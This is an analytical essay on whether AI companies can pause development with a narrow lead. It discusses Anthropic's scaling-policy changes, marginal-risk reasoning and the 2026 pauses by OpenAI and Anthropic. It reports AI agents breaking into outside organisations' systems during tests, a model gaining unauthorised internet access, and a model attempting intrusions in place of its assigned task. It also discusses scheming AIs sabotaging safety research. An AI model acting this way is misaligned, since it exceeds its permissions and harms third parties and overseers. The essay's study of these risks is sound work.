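AI labour is the best reply to the complaint that a few months are too short. If AI did all the work, three weeks would be enough for more than a year of research. The last row is much less encouraging, because people do a tenth of the work themselves and that tenth takes up most of the time. For 12 months of research, their part takes 1.2 months and the AI's part takes just over half a month. A faster AI would shorten only its own part, so a company with three weeks could not finish even if its AI were infinitely fast.

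People may have to do much more than a tenth of the work. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what Agent-3, an earlier model, does in one day. A company that doesn't trust its AI also has to check the AI's safety research especially carefully, because a scheming AI would have reason to sabotage that research in particular. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats automated alignment research as essential because human researchers are too scarce and slow, but notes that the time available matters even if AI does most or all of the work.

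The losses could also be larger. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks from about six months to two before OpenBrain slows down. If OpenBrain kept one month in reserve, it would have one month left for safety work. A theft during the pause could eliminate that month too.

A company could also slow down instead of stopping completely. If it kept developing AI at half its rival's speed, it would use up only half a month of lead each month, so a lead of three and a half months would last seven. If it moved half its resources to safety work, it would do as much in total as if it had stopped and moved all of them. Slowing down would suit outside reviews and long experiments, which take a fixed number of weeks however much the company spends on them. But unlike a company that stopped, it would be building more dangerous systems throughout those seven months.

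This assumes that the company knows how large its lead is. Suppose it believes it is six months ahead and plans to pause for three and a half, but its lead is only three and a half months. With the same loss of a month and a half, a rival would pass it after two months. If it underestimates its lead instead, it will end the pause with safety work unfinished, even though it had time to continue. The September 2026 scores were too imprecise to prevent either mistake.

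### How the company got its lead

Two leads of the same length can be worth very different amounts. Suppose two companies would each reach dangerous AI in 24 months, but a chip shortage delays one of them by six months. The other now has a six-month lead, and it can put off the first dangerous system until month 30 by spending all of that lead.

Now suppose that nothing delays the rival and the leader gets ahead by working faster, so that it could finish in month 18. It again has a six-month lead, but if it spends all of it, the first dangerous system still arrives in month 24. If the leader's success also pushes the rival to finish three months sooner, the lead is only three months and the system arrives in month 21, leaving everyone with less time than if the leader had not sped up.

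The leader may still have gained something, because time near the end is more useful than time at the beginning. Researchers can learn more about a dangerous system from one that is nearly as capable than from one that is two years behind it. In the race that ends in month 24, the leader has six months with such a system before its rival catches up, which it would not have had if the two had stayed level. So racing doesn't necessarily make things worse if the company then stops. If it spends the six months on further progress instead, it has only made the danger arrive sooner.

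A lead in chips also lasts longer than one in training methods, and the company can directly use its extra chips to run AIs that do safety research. OpenBrain's second lead in *AI 2027* is a lead in chips. Plan C depends on the lead a company has when AI starts to automate research, and a company that is well ahead today could have lost its lead by then.

A leader can pause for longer if its rival depends on it for progress. A Chinese company that progressed mostly by stealing American models would slow down whenever the Americans did. If it could progress only a fifth as fast without new models to steal, a lead of three and a half months would last 17 and a half months during an American pause. The AI 2040 roadmap calls such a slowdown "basically free" and says American companies might do best to match China's pace. The American companies would have to slow down together, because if only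 one did, another would take the lead and the rival would have something new to steal.

### Would a company really slow down?

Plan C calls for a pause when the company's AI is most valuable. Every chip the company uses for safety research is one it can't use to serve customers or train the next model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best systems for internal research, but releases one when its competitors' public models catch up with the one it is selling. A company under that sort of pressure might use up its lead on products without ever deciding against safety work.

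People inside the companies seemed well aware of this in 2026. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

Whether this is a good reason not to slow down depends on how likely the company is to be overtaken and by whom. Suppose its AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster now and a 20 per cent chance after a pause, while the nearest rival's AI has a 60 per cent chance. If only the first system matters, the pause lowers the overall risk as long as the rival has less than a 50 per cent chance of overtaking during it. If the rival is as careful as the leader and would also pause, being overtaken would do little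 harm. But if several companies follow within weeks, at least one of them may well be careless, and the leader is reasonably safe from being overtaken only in the first weeks of the pause.

Those weeks may still be very useful. Some failures are obvious enough to find quickly once somebody looks, and a company that never pauses may not look. In *AI 2027*, the contradictory answers that expose Agent-4 come early in the slowdown, long before anyone knows how to build a better model. A short pause should therefore be more useful for finding out that an AI is unsafe than for making it safe. Finding out helps only if the company is prepared to act on bad news after its lead has run out.

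The company can also use the time to seek a longer pause. The AI 2040 roadmap has the company put some of its AI labour into technology for verifying international agreements and into demonstrations of danger that might persuade governments to act. Karnofsky wanted Magma to make similar use of any evidence that its safety measures were failing. If this worked, one company's lead of a few months could turn into the years that Plans A and B provide. Governments might need more than a few months to respond, though, so the company would do better to start before it pauses.

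### Without enough of a lead

A company with no lead is left with Plan D, in which a small team gets as much safety research as it can out of the company's AI, with limited computing power and no authority to slow anything down. The team may have reason to put off some of its work until more capable models arrive, since it can't stop the company from building them and they will be better at research. Under Plan C, waiting for those models would be reckless, because the company could choose to stop building them.

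Companies that are level with each other could also pool their systems. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to Karnofsky, suggests that the leading companies agree to deploy whichever of their systems is best aligned, no matter who built it. Magma might then hold back a fairly safe system because another company had a safer one. This would remove much of the reason to race, and the lead that mattered would be the group's lead over the next developer outside it. But the companies would have to agree on how to measure alignment, which is hard even within one company, and each would have to accept a rival's system being chosen over its own.

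Finally, a company can stop and let itself be overtaken, which the AI 2040 roadmap calls "self immolation". The company puts everything into safety research and gives the results to whoever is ahead. This needs no lead, though the company has to be near enough to the frontier for its results to be useful. Giving up first place would also show governments and competitors that the company meant its warnings. The plan resembles OpenAI's promise to stop and assist, except that the company doesn't wait for a rival it considers careful. Chief executives would almost certainly resist. They could argue, perhaps correctly, that a competitor would use the research poorly, but a company that only wanted to keep its lead could make the same argument.

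## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how it became conditional on a lead

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind them, whether or not it was ahead of its rivals. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay only in certain situations, above all when it has a significant lead.

### The 2023 promise and its exception

Anthropic made the original promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, which other companies later copied. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they would need. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, still called this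 "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

This promise applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead. Even in third place, it would have had to pause on the same terms as if it were leading, and accept that its rivals would pull further ahead.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Anthropic greatly widened the exception in October 2024. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without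 equivalent protection. It would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

With several rivals only months behind, one of them will often be about to pass the threshold Anthropic has just reached. So by 2024 the promise was already much weaker in a close race than it sounded, though Anthropic would still have had to show that a rival's safeguards were worse.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

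Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective-action problem. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, it argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

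Anthropic therefore separated its own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for all developers. It promises to promote those recommendations, but does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

| Dangerous capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
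| Helping expert teams to make new, far deadlier ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage by an AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on what its models can do, how they behave and how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
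| Automating AI research | Do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test for misalignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that neither hostile states, nor company insiders, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

Most of Anthropic's own plans are tasks it can carry out, while the recommendations describe how safe the result should be. A company can log everything its AI does and still be unable to show that the AI is safe. But the tasks are easier to keep up in a race. One was to build an internal method of breaking through its models' safeguards that worked as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company did it on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

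Anthropic also moved its most demanding security standard, protection against state-backed hackers, into the recommendations. This makes any lead less secure, since Anthropic could begin a delay with a six-month lead and lose it to a theft in the first week.

### When Anthropic would still delay

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic describes three situations in which its rivals' position would affect what it does. The last row of the table follows from the other rows and is not in the appendix.

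| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
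| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one of them can't show that its systems are safe | No promise to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic needs a lead over its nearest competitor, however careful that competitor is. Unreleased models count, because the condition is about what companies develop. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months.

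Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers any lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals keep up their pace, it can delay for up to four months. If it needs 12 months to show that its model is safe, it may resume after four with the work unfinished. Under the 2023 promise, it would have had to wait all 12 months, unless it could use the exception. The new promise is a public commitment to something like Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company uses its lead for safety work and then proceeds.

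The standard of proof further weakens the promise. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of what its competitors will *not* soon develop. It can't see their unreleased models, and it may continue if it is unsure.

Public benchmark scores can't show whether Anthropic is far enough ahead unless its lead is very large. On Epoch AI's index, the measured gap between two top models could be off by as much as 3.6 months in either direction. If "soon" meant six months, Anthropic would need a measured lead of nearly ten months to be confident that its true lead was more than six. OpenAI's lead in the first half of 2026 was four months at most.

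The promise about careful competitors could apply even when several companies are level. But it applies only if every close competitor can make a strong safety argument, so Anthropic is less likely to be committed to a delay as more companies reach the frontier. If each competitor independently has an 80 per cent chance of being able to make such an argument, the chance that all of them can is 64 per cent with two competitors and 33 per cent with five.

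Another problem is that if every company made this promise, each could wait for the others to prove first that they were careful. In response, Anthropic says it will make its own precautions easy for outsiders to check, and it hopes its rivals will do the same.

Without a significant lead, Anthropic still has its own plans, its public reports and its promises to match good precautions elsewhere. It can also choose to stop, and in April 2026 it added to the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the promises don't cover. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by six weeks.

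### Applying the test in autumn 2026

Whether the promise to delay applies depends first on what counts as "highly capable". In version 3.0, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Some readers were unsure whether that meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of AI progress.

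Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, gives two ways the company can cross the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

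In September 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index was rising by about 14 points a year. If that is the normal rate, the threshold would be 28 points a year, and public scores were not rising nearly that fast. Anthropic could still have expected such a jump from models it was working on, so outsiders couldn't rule out that it was about to have a highly capable model.

But Anthropic couldn't have met the other conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at the top of the index that month, so Anthropic had no significant lead on released models. It also couldn't have had clear evidence that OpenAI wouldn't soon build a highly capable model. A much better unreleased model at Anthropic wouldn't have changed this, since OpenAI might have had one too.

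*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in documents for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. As Zinner says, both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

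On a natural reading, then, Anthropic expected to have a highly capable model soon. It had announced that AI was about to double the pace of its own progress, which is the situation the policy treats as most dangerous. But Google and OpenAI also released new flagship models that month, and with rivals that close, Anthropic's promise to delay still didn't apply.

It is unclear whether the announcement met even the first condition. The threshold can now depend on the pace of AI progress in general, but Appendix A still refers to a highly capable *model*. Anthropic could argue that it had crossed the threshold without having built such a model or being about to build one.

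### Arguing from marginal risk

Anthropic would be arguing from marginal risk if it went ahead with a dangerous system on the grounds that its rivals' systems are dangerous anyway. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's system adds to the risk other developers' systems already pose. The policy allows this argument under certain conditions.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and its most dangerous internal ones. When it believes the whole industry is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead on the grounds that its own marginal risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the report. It must also explain how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If a model poses a significant risk in absolute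 terms, Anthropic must admit this even if the model adds little risk.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and is supposed to keep the company to its public mission. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report themselves. The trust may be a weaker check than this suggests, because the founders and employees can together overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the flotation documents by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

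Marginal-risk arguments are dangerous when everyone uses them. Suppose six companies each run a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and these chances are independent. The total risk is 74 per cent. If one company stopped, it would fall to 67 per cent, so each company can truthfully say that it adds only seven percentage points. If all six continue for this reason, the risk stays at 74 per cent, even though they could remove it by stopping together.

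The argument's strength also depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it. If a rival's unguarded model already provides that help, a guarded model of similar ability adds very little risk. But a misaligned AI at one company doesn't make a misaligned AI at another any safer. In the example, the seventh point of risk is smaller than the company's own 20 per cent only because another company's AI may cause the catastrophe anyway.

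Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk it adds beyond the dangers that other systems "unavoidably" pose, but developers respond to one another. OpenAI released ChatGPT earlier than planned because of a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm credibly promises to. Anthropic doesn't have to report how its releases affect its rivals' speed. If its releases make rivals hurry, an analysis that omits this effect will underestimate the risk Anthropic adds.

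### The case for dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. He thought it made little sense for the company to restrict itself while its competitors raced ahead.

Armstrong's race model only partly supports this argument, because in that model a leader's binding promise can work when it has one close rival but fails when it has two. In autumn 2026 Anthropic had at least two close rivals, OpenAI and Google, so the case for a unilateral promise to stop looks weak, though it would look stronger if the field narrowed to two developers.

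Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original promise and led the work on version 3.0, also thinks the old policy gave the company a bad incentive. Crossing a threshold could mean a pause or very expensive safeguards, so Anthropic had a reason to convince itself that its models hadn't crossed one. If crossing one means only more work and more reporting, the company can be frank about the danger. He thinks there is unlikely to be enough regulation to solve the problem, and says that no one can yet meet the strictest security standards.

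Some evidence suggests he was right that thresholds are hard to judge. The old policy had a lower threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold.

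A critic can read the same events less kindly, since Anthropic dropped a requirement shortly before it was likely to apply. Both explanations could be true, because a company may honestly find a threshold hard to measure and also be relieved to drop it.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with version 3.0 at first, but came to see it more favourably. They compare it with two realistic alternatives, in which Anthropic either paused and fell behind, or kept the promise on paper and used the exception when it mattered. The second option would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer a company that says openly what it won't do. But their comparison leaves out narrower promises that would still be binding, though they suggest some themselves, such as a minimum level of spending on safety or a board vote before Anthropic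 releases any model above a certain capability.

### The case against

The simplest objection is that Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the promise and that abandoning it makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance rather than breaking the promise when the time came to keep it.

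Anthropic's defenders can point to the exception, which had always made the promise conditional in principle. Williams and Freund accept this but add that Anthropic let many people believe the promise was binding and didn't correct them. I think the objection still holds. An agreement between close rivals to slow down would work only if each believed the others would stick to it when that became hard, and a company that had kept a hard promise would be easier to believe. Mowshowitz also reports the view of the forecaster Peter Wildeford that if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations even while it is ahead, the experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed.

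Critics also object that Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions are met. It judges its own models, its rivals' models and the size of its lead, and a delay would cost it a lot of money. Williams and Freund say it is in effect grading its own homework. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations yet do this sort of outside review. It promises one only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outsiders couldn't judge the report's conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for a review, and it has to approve the reviewers.

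The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much room there is for judgment. Days before its release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as three. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic therefore couldn't say with confidence that Mythos was below the threshold of double progress. (METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close.)

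An example in Anthropic's policy helps show what the estimate implies. Suppose that in a normal year companies triple both the computing power they use and what they get out of each unit of it, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain, so a company that achieves that in one year has doubled its rate of progress. If AI doubles only the rate at which efficiency improves, computing power triples and efficiency rises ninefold in a year. That is a 27-fold gain, equal to one and a half normal years of progress. To double overall progress while computing power grows as usual, AI would have to triple the rate at which efficiency improves.

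If METR's figure refers to efficiency, its central estimate of 1.9 means that overall progress was about 1.45 times as fast as normal, well below the threshold. Its upper estimate of three would put overall progress exactly at the threshold. These estimates give both sides a little support. Anthropic's judgment was reasonable, but nobody could have been confident in it, as the company acknowledged.

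The last major objection is that the old promise put pressure on lawmakers and rivals, who would have had to take notice if a leading company had stopped work because its own AI was too dangerous. Williams and Freund doubt that a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead anyway would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, which limits how much pressure they think has been lost.

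They argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should make it campaign harder for regulation. If one company can't be careful alone, the obvious remedy is rules that bind all of them. In November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, accused Anthropic of doing the reverse. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI while telling potential investors that it is the company's competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Tegmark is an opponent, but Mowshowitz read the flotation documents similarly. He found that Anthropic presented self-improving AI as the core of its business plan and was not willing to slow frontier AI development on its own.

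### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave room to relax their precautions if others don't take any, but neither makes them depend on a lead.

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This resembles Anthropic's 2024 exception. OpenAI starts from full safeguards and must justify lowering them, while Anthropic now starts from a lower level and promises more only in favourable conditions.

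OpenAI's condition is also easier for outsiders to check, because a rival's release is public. Nobody has to predict what competitors will build or decide whether a lead is significant.

Google DeepMind had made a distinction like Anthropic's a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company takes them. Whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. Google DeepMind didn't set out a procedure like OpenAI's for deciding when others had done too little.

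When many developers are close together, one company's use of such an exception can lead another to use its own, so the least careful developer would largely determine how careful the others had to be. If one company releases a dangerous model with few safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards to just above that level, and Google DeepMind can then point to two companies that aren't taking the precautions it recommends.

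A lead would delay this but not prevent it. The careless company's model only has to be dangerous enough to count as high-risk, not as good as OpenAI's latest. If OpenAI reached that level six months before a careless rival, it couldn't use the exception during those six months. After that it could, even if it was still well ahead.

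## The pauses of 2026: what single developers did with close rivals

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work for safety reasons while close rivals continued at least some of theirs. These pauses are the best evidence so far on whether a company with a narrow lead can stop, though outsiders know about them mostly from the companies themselves.

The pauses of 2026 affected different stages of development, so their lengths are hard to compare. After pretraining a model, a company usually trains it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The company then tests the model, uses it internally and perhaps releases it. It can pause one of these stages and continue with the rest.

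### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or might reach the internet. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

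OpenAI announced this on 18 August, when the two weeks were over but its largest planned RL run was still on hold. On 7 August, it had decided that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed work on Astra too, although the model had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

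OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. If the hold on the large run began when OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, it lasted just over five weeks. But OpenAI called the run "planned" in one statement and "restarted" in the next, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, and how much training the hold prevented.

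Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) added that OpenAI had moved resources to safety.

The new safeguards may delay OpenAI more than the pause did. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checks. If all of OpenAI's progress came from monitored work and its computing power were fixed, it would do ten months of work in a year. The real loss should be smaller, because the monitoring requirement doesn't cover everything OpenAI does, but it could easily exceed two weeks.

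### Anthropic's halts in the same weeks

Anthropic found in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' computer systems during tests. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar.

Anthropic then stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also paused higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks. By 31 August, the evaluations and most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until they had a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic didn't say when the halts began, but they probably fell between 23 July and 31 August.

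It had also slowed some work in the spring, before it knew of any of these incidents. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and fixed those before using them again. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features.

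### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped all RL training and internal use of its frontier models, a broader halt than in the summer. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders couldn't tell that training had resumed. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses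 that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks earlier, the company had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date.

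### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

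Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. But its smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Amodei expected this to make up for part of the delay. If it made up for a third of a six-week delay, the next model would be four weeks late.

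Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, Scripps News reports, and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained one to research future models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about four fifths of the 1.7-month gap between the two best released models in September. He still considers a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

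Outsiders can't easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose the pause if it were a cover for racing ahead.

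Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the documents for its stock-market flotation, about a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, and even the critical blogger believes that Anthropic moved something. But this doesn't show how firm the original date was.

OpenAI responded to similar concerns on the same day by calling for shared standards. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described OpenAI as echoing Anthropic's call for guardrails, which does not mean that OpenAI matched Anthropic's six-week delay.

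### What the companies released meanwhile

The table sets each pause beside some of the models that the pausing company and its rivals released during it or soon afterwards.

| Pause | Releases by the pausing company | Releases by rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two weeks of RL training, and the largest run until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra, early September | New version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, August |
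| Anthropic: cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL, probably late July to late August | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | New version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, August; GPT-6 Astra, early September |
| OpenAI: RL training and internal use of frontier models, 20 September to 1 October | New flagship, by 18 November | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| OpenAI: rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September | New flagship, by 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November; Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November |
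| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November to January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November; new OpenAI flagship, by 18 November |

During a training pause, a company can still release models it has already trained. Anthropic released two in November while it was delaying the pretraining of their successor. If that delay causes Anthropic to lose its position, the effect will appear months later, when the successor would have been ready.

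The effects of a delay can also go unnoticed when a company has an unreleased model, because it can release that model while the next one is late. In mid-August, Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

### Can a company with a narrow lead stop?

Two companies paused in 2026 and neither fell out of the leading group, which is the simplest argument that a single developer can pause despite having close rivals. Astra topped Epoch AI's index days after OpenAI ended its summer hold. To stop completely for 11 days without being overtaken, a company needs an 11-day lead over its nearest rival. If OpenAI was 1.7 months ahead when it paused in September, and its rivals kept up their pace, it would still have been about 1.3 months ahead afterwards. Even a company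 with no lead would have fallen only 11 days behind, and the top model changes about every seven weeks.

Investors didn't seem alarmed when Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the announcement, because index funds had to buy the stock the same day.

The summer pauses are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at about the same time. If two companies are level and both stop for two weeks, neither falls behind. Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during tests, so four rivals had similar reasons for caution within a few months. The September pause is a better test, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after that pause began.

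Most of the halts also followed incidents. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has to repair its own, and it may stop because continuing would be reckless even by commercial standards. Stopping then doesn't show that it would stop over a danger that hadn't yet caused harm. OpenAI's August slowdown of Astra is more encouraging on this point, because the company acted on preliminary test results. Anthropic's November delay is too, if the company's account is accurate.

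Anthropic came closest to deliberately giving up a lead when it delayed releasing Mythos earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic could still use Mythos for its own research during the delay, so it may have lost customers without losing much of its lead in capability. That lead may also have been smaller than Amodei thought, since GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos at cyberattacks less than three months into the delay.

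All these pauses were short compared with what safety plans call for. OpenAI's two halts to RL training totaled 25 days and Anthropic's pause lasted six weeks, both less than the two months at the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. Both companies spent much of that time isolating and monitoring their systems, which would help contain a misaligned AI but wouldn't make it trustworthy.

The summer pause also did not prevent further trouble. OpenAI began its September pause 23 days after restarting its largest run. The weaknesses its agents then found had survived weeks of security work. This suggests that a few weeks are enough to fix known problems but not to find most of the others.

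### What would have happened without the pauses

Nobody outside the companies knows how long the pauses delayed their models, because neither had published the schedule it would otherwise have followed. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but Axios reported in August that the timing of the release was unclear even before the slowdown. A month's delay to one stage may delay the finished model by a month, or not at all if another stage was going to take longer anyway.

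It is equally hard to tell how rivals reacted. They might have hurried to take advantage, or slowed down because the pause made the danger more credible. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, but after finding incidents of its own, it might still have paused its evaluations even if OpenAI had kept training.

The safety benefits are uncertain too. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran both models without their usual safeguards. It credits Astra's better behaviour to several projects that began well before the pause, so a version of Astra trained without interruption might have done just as well.

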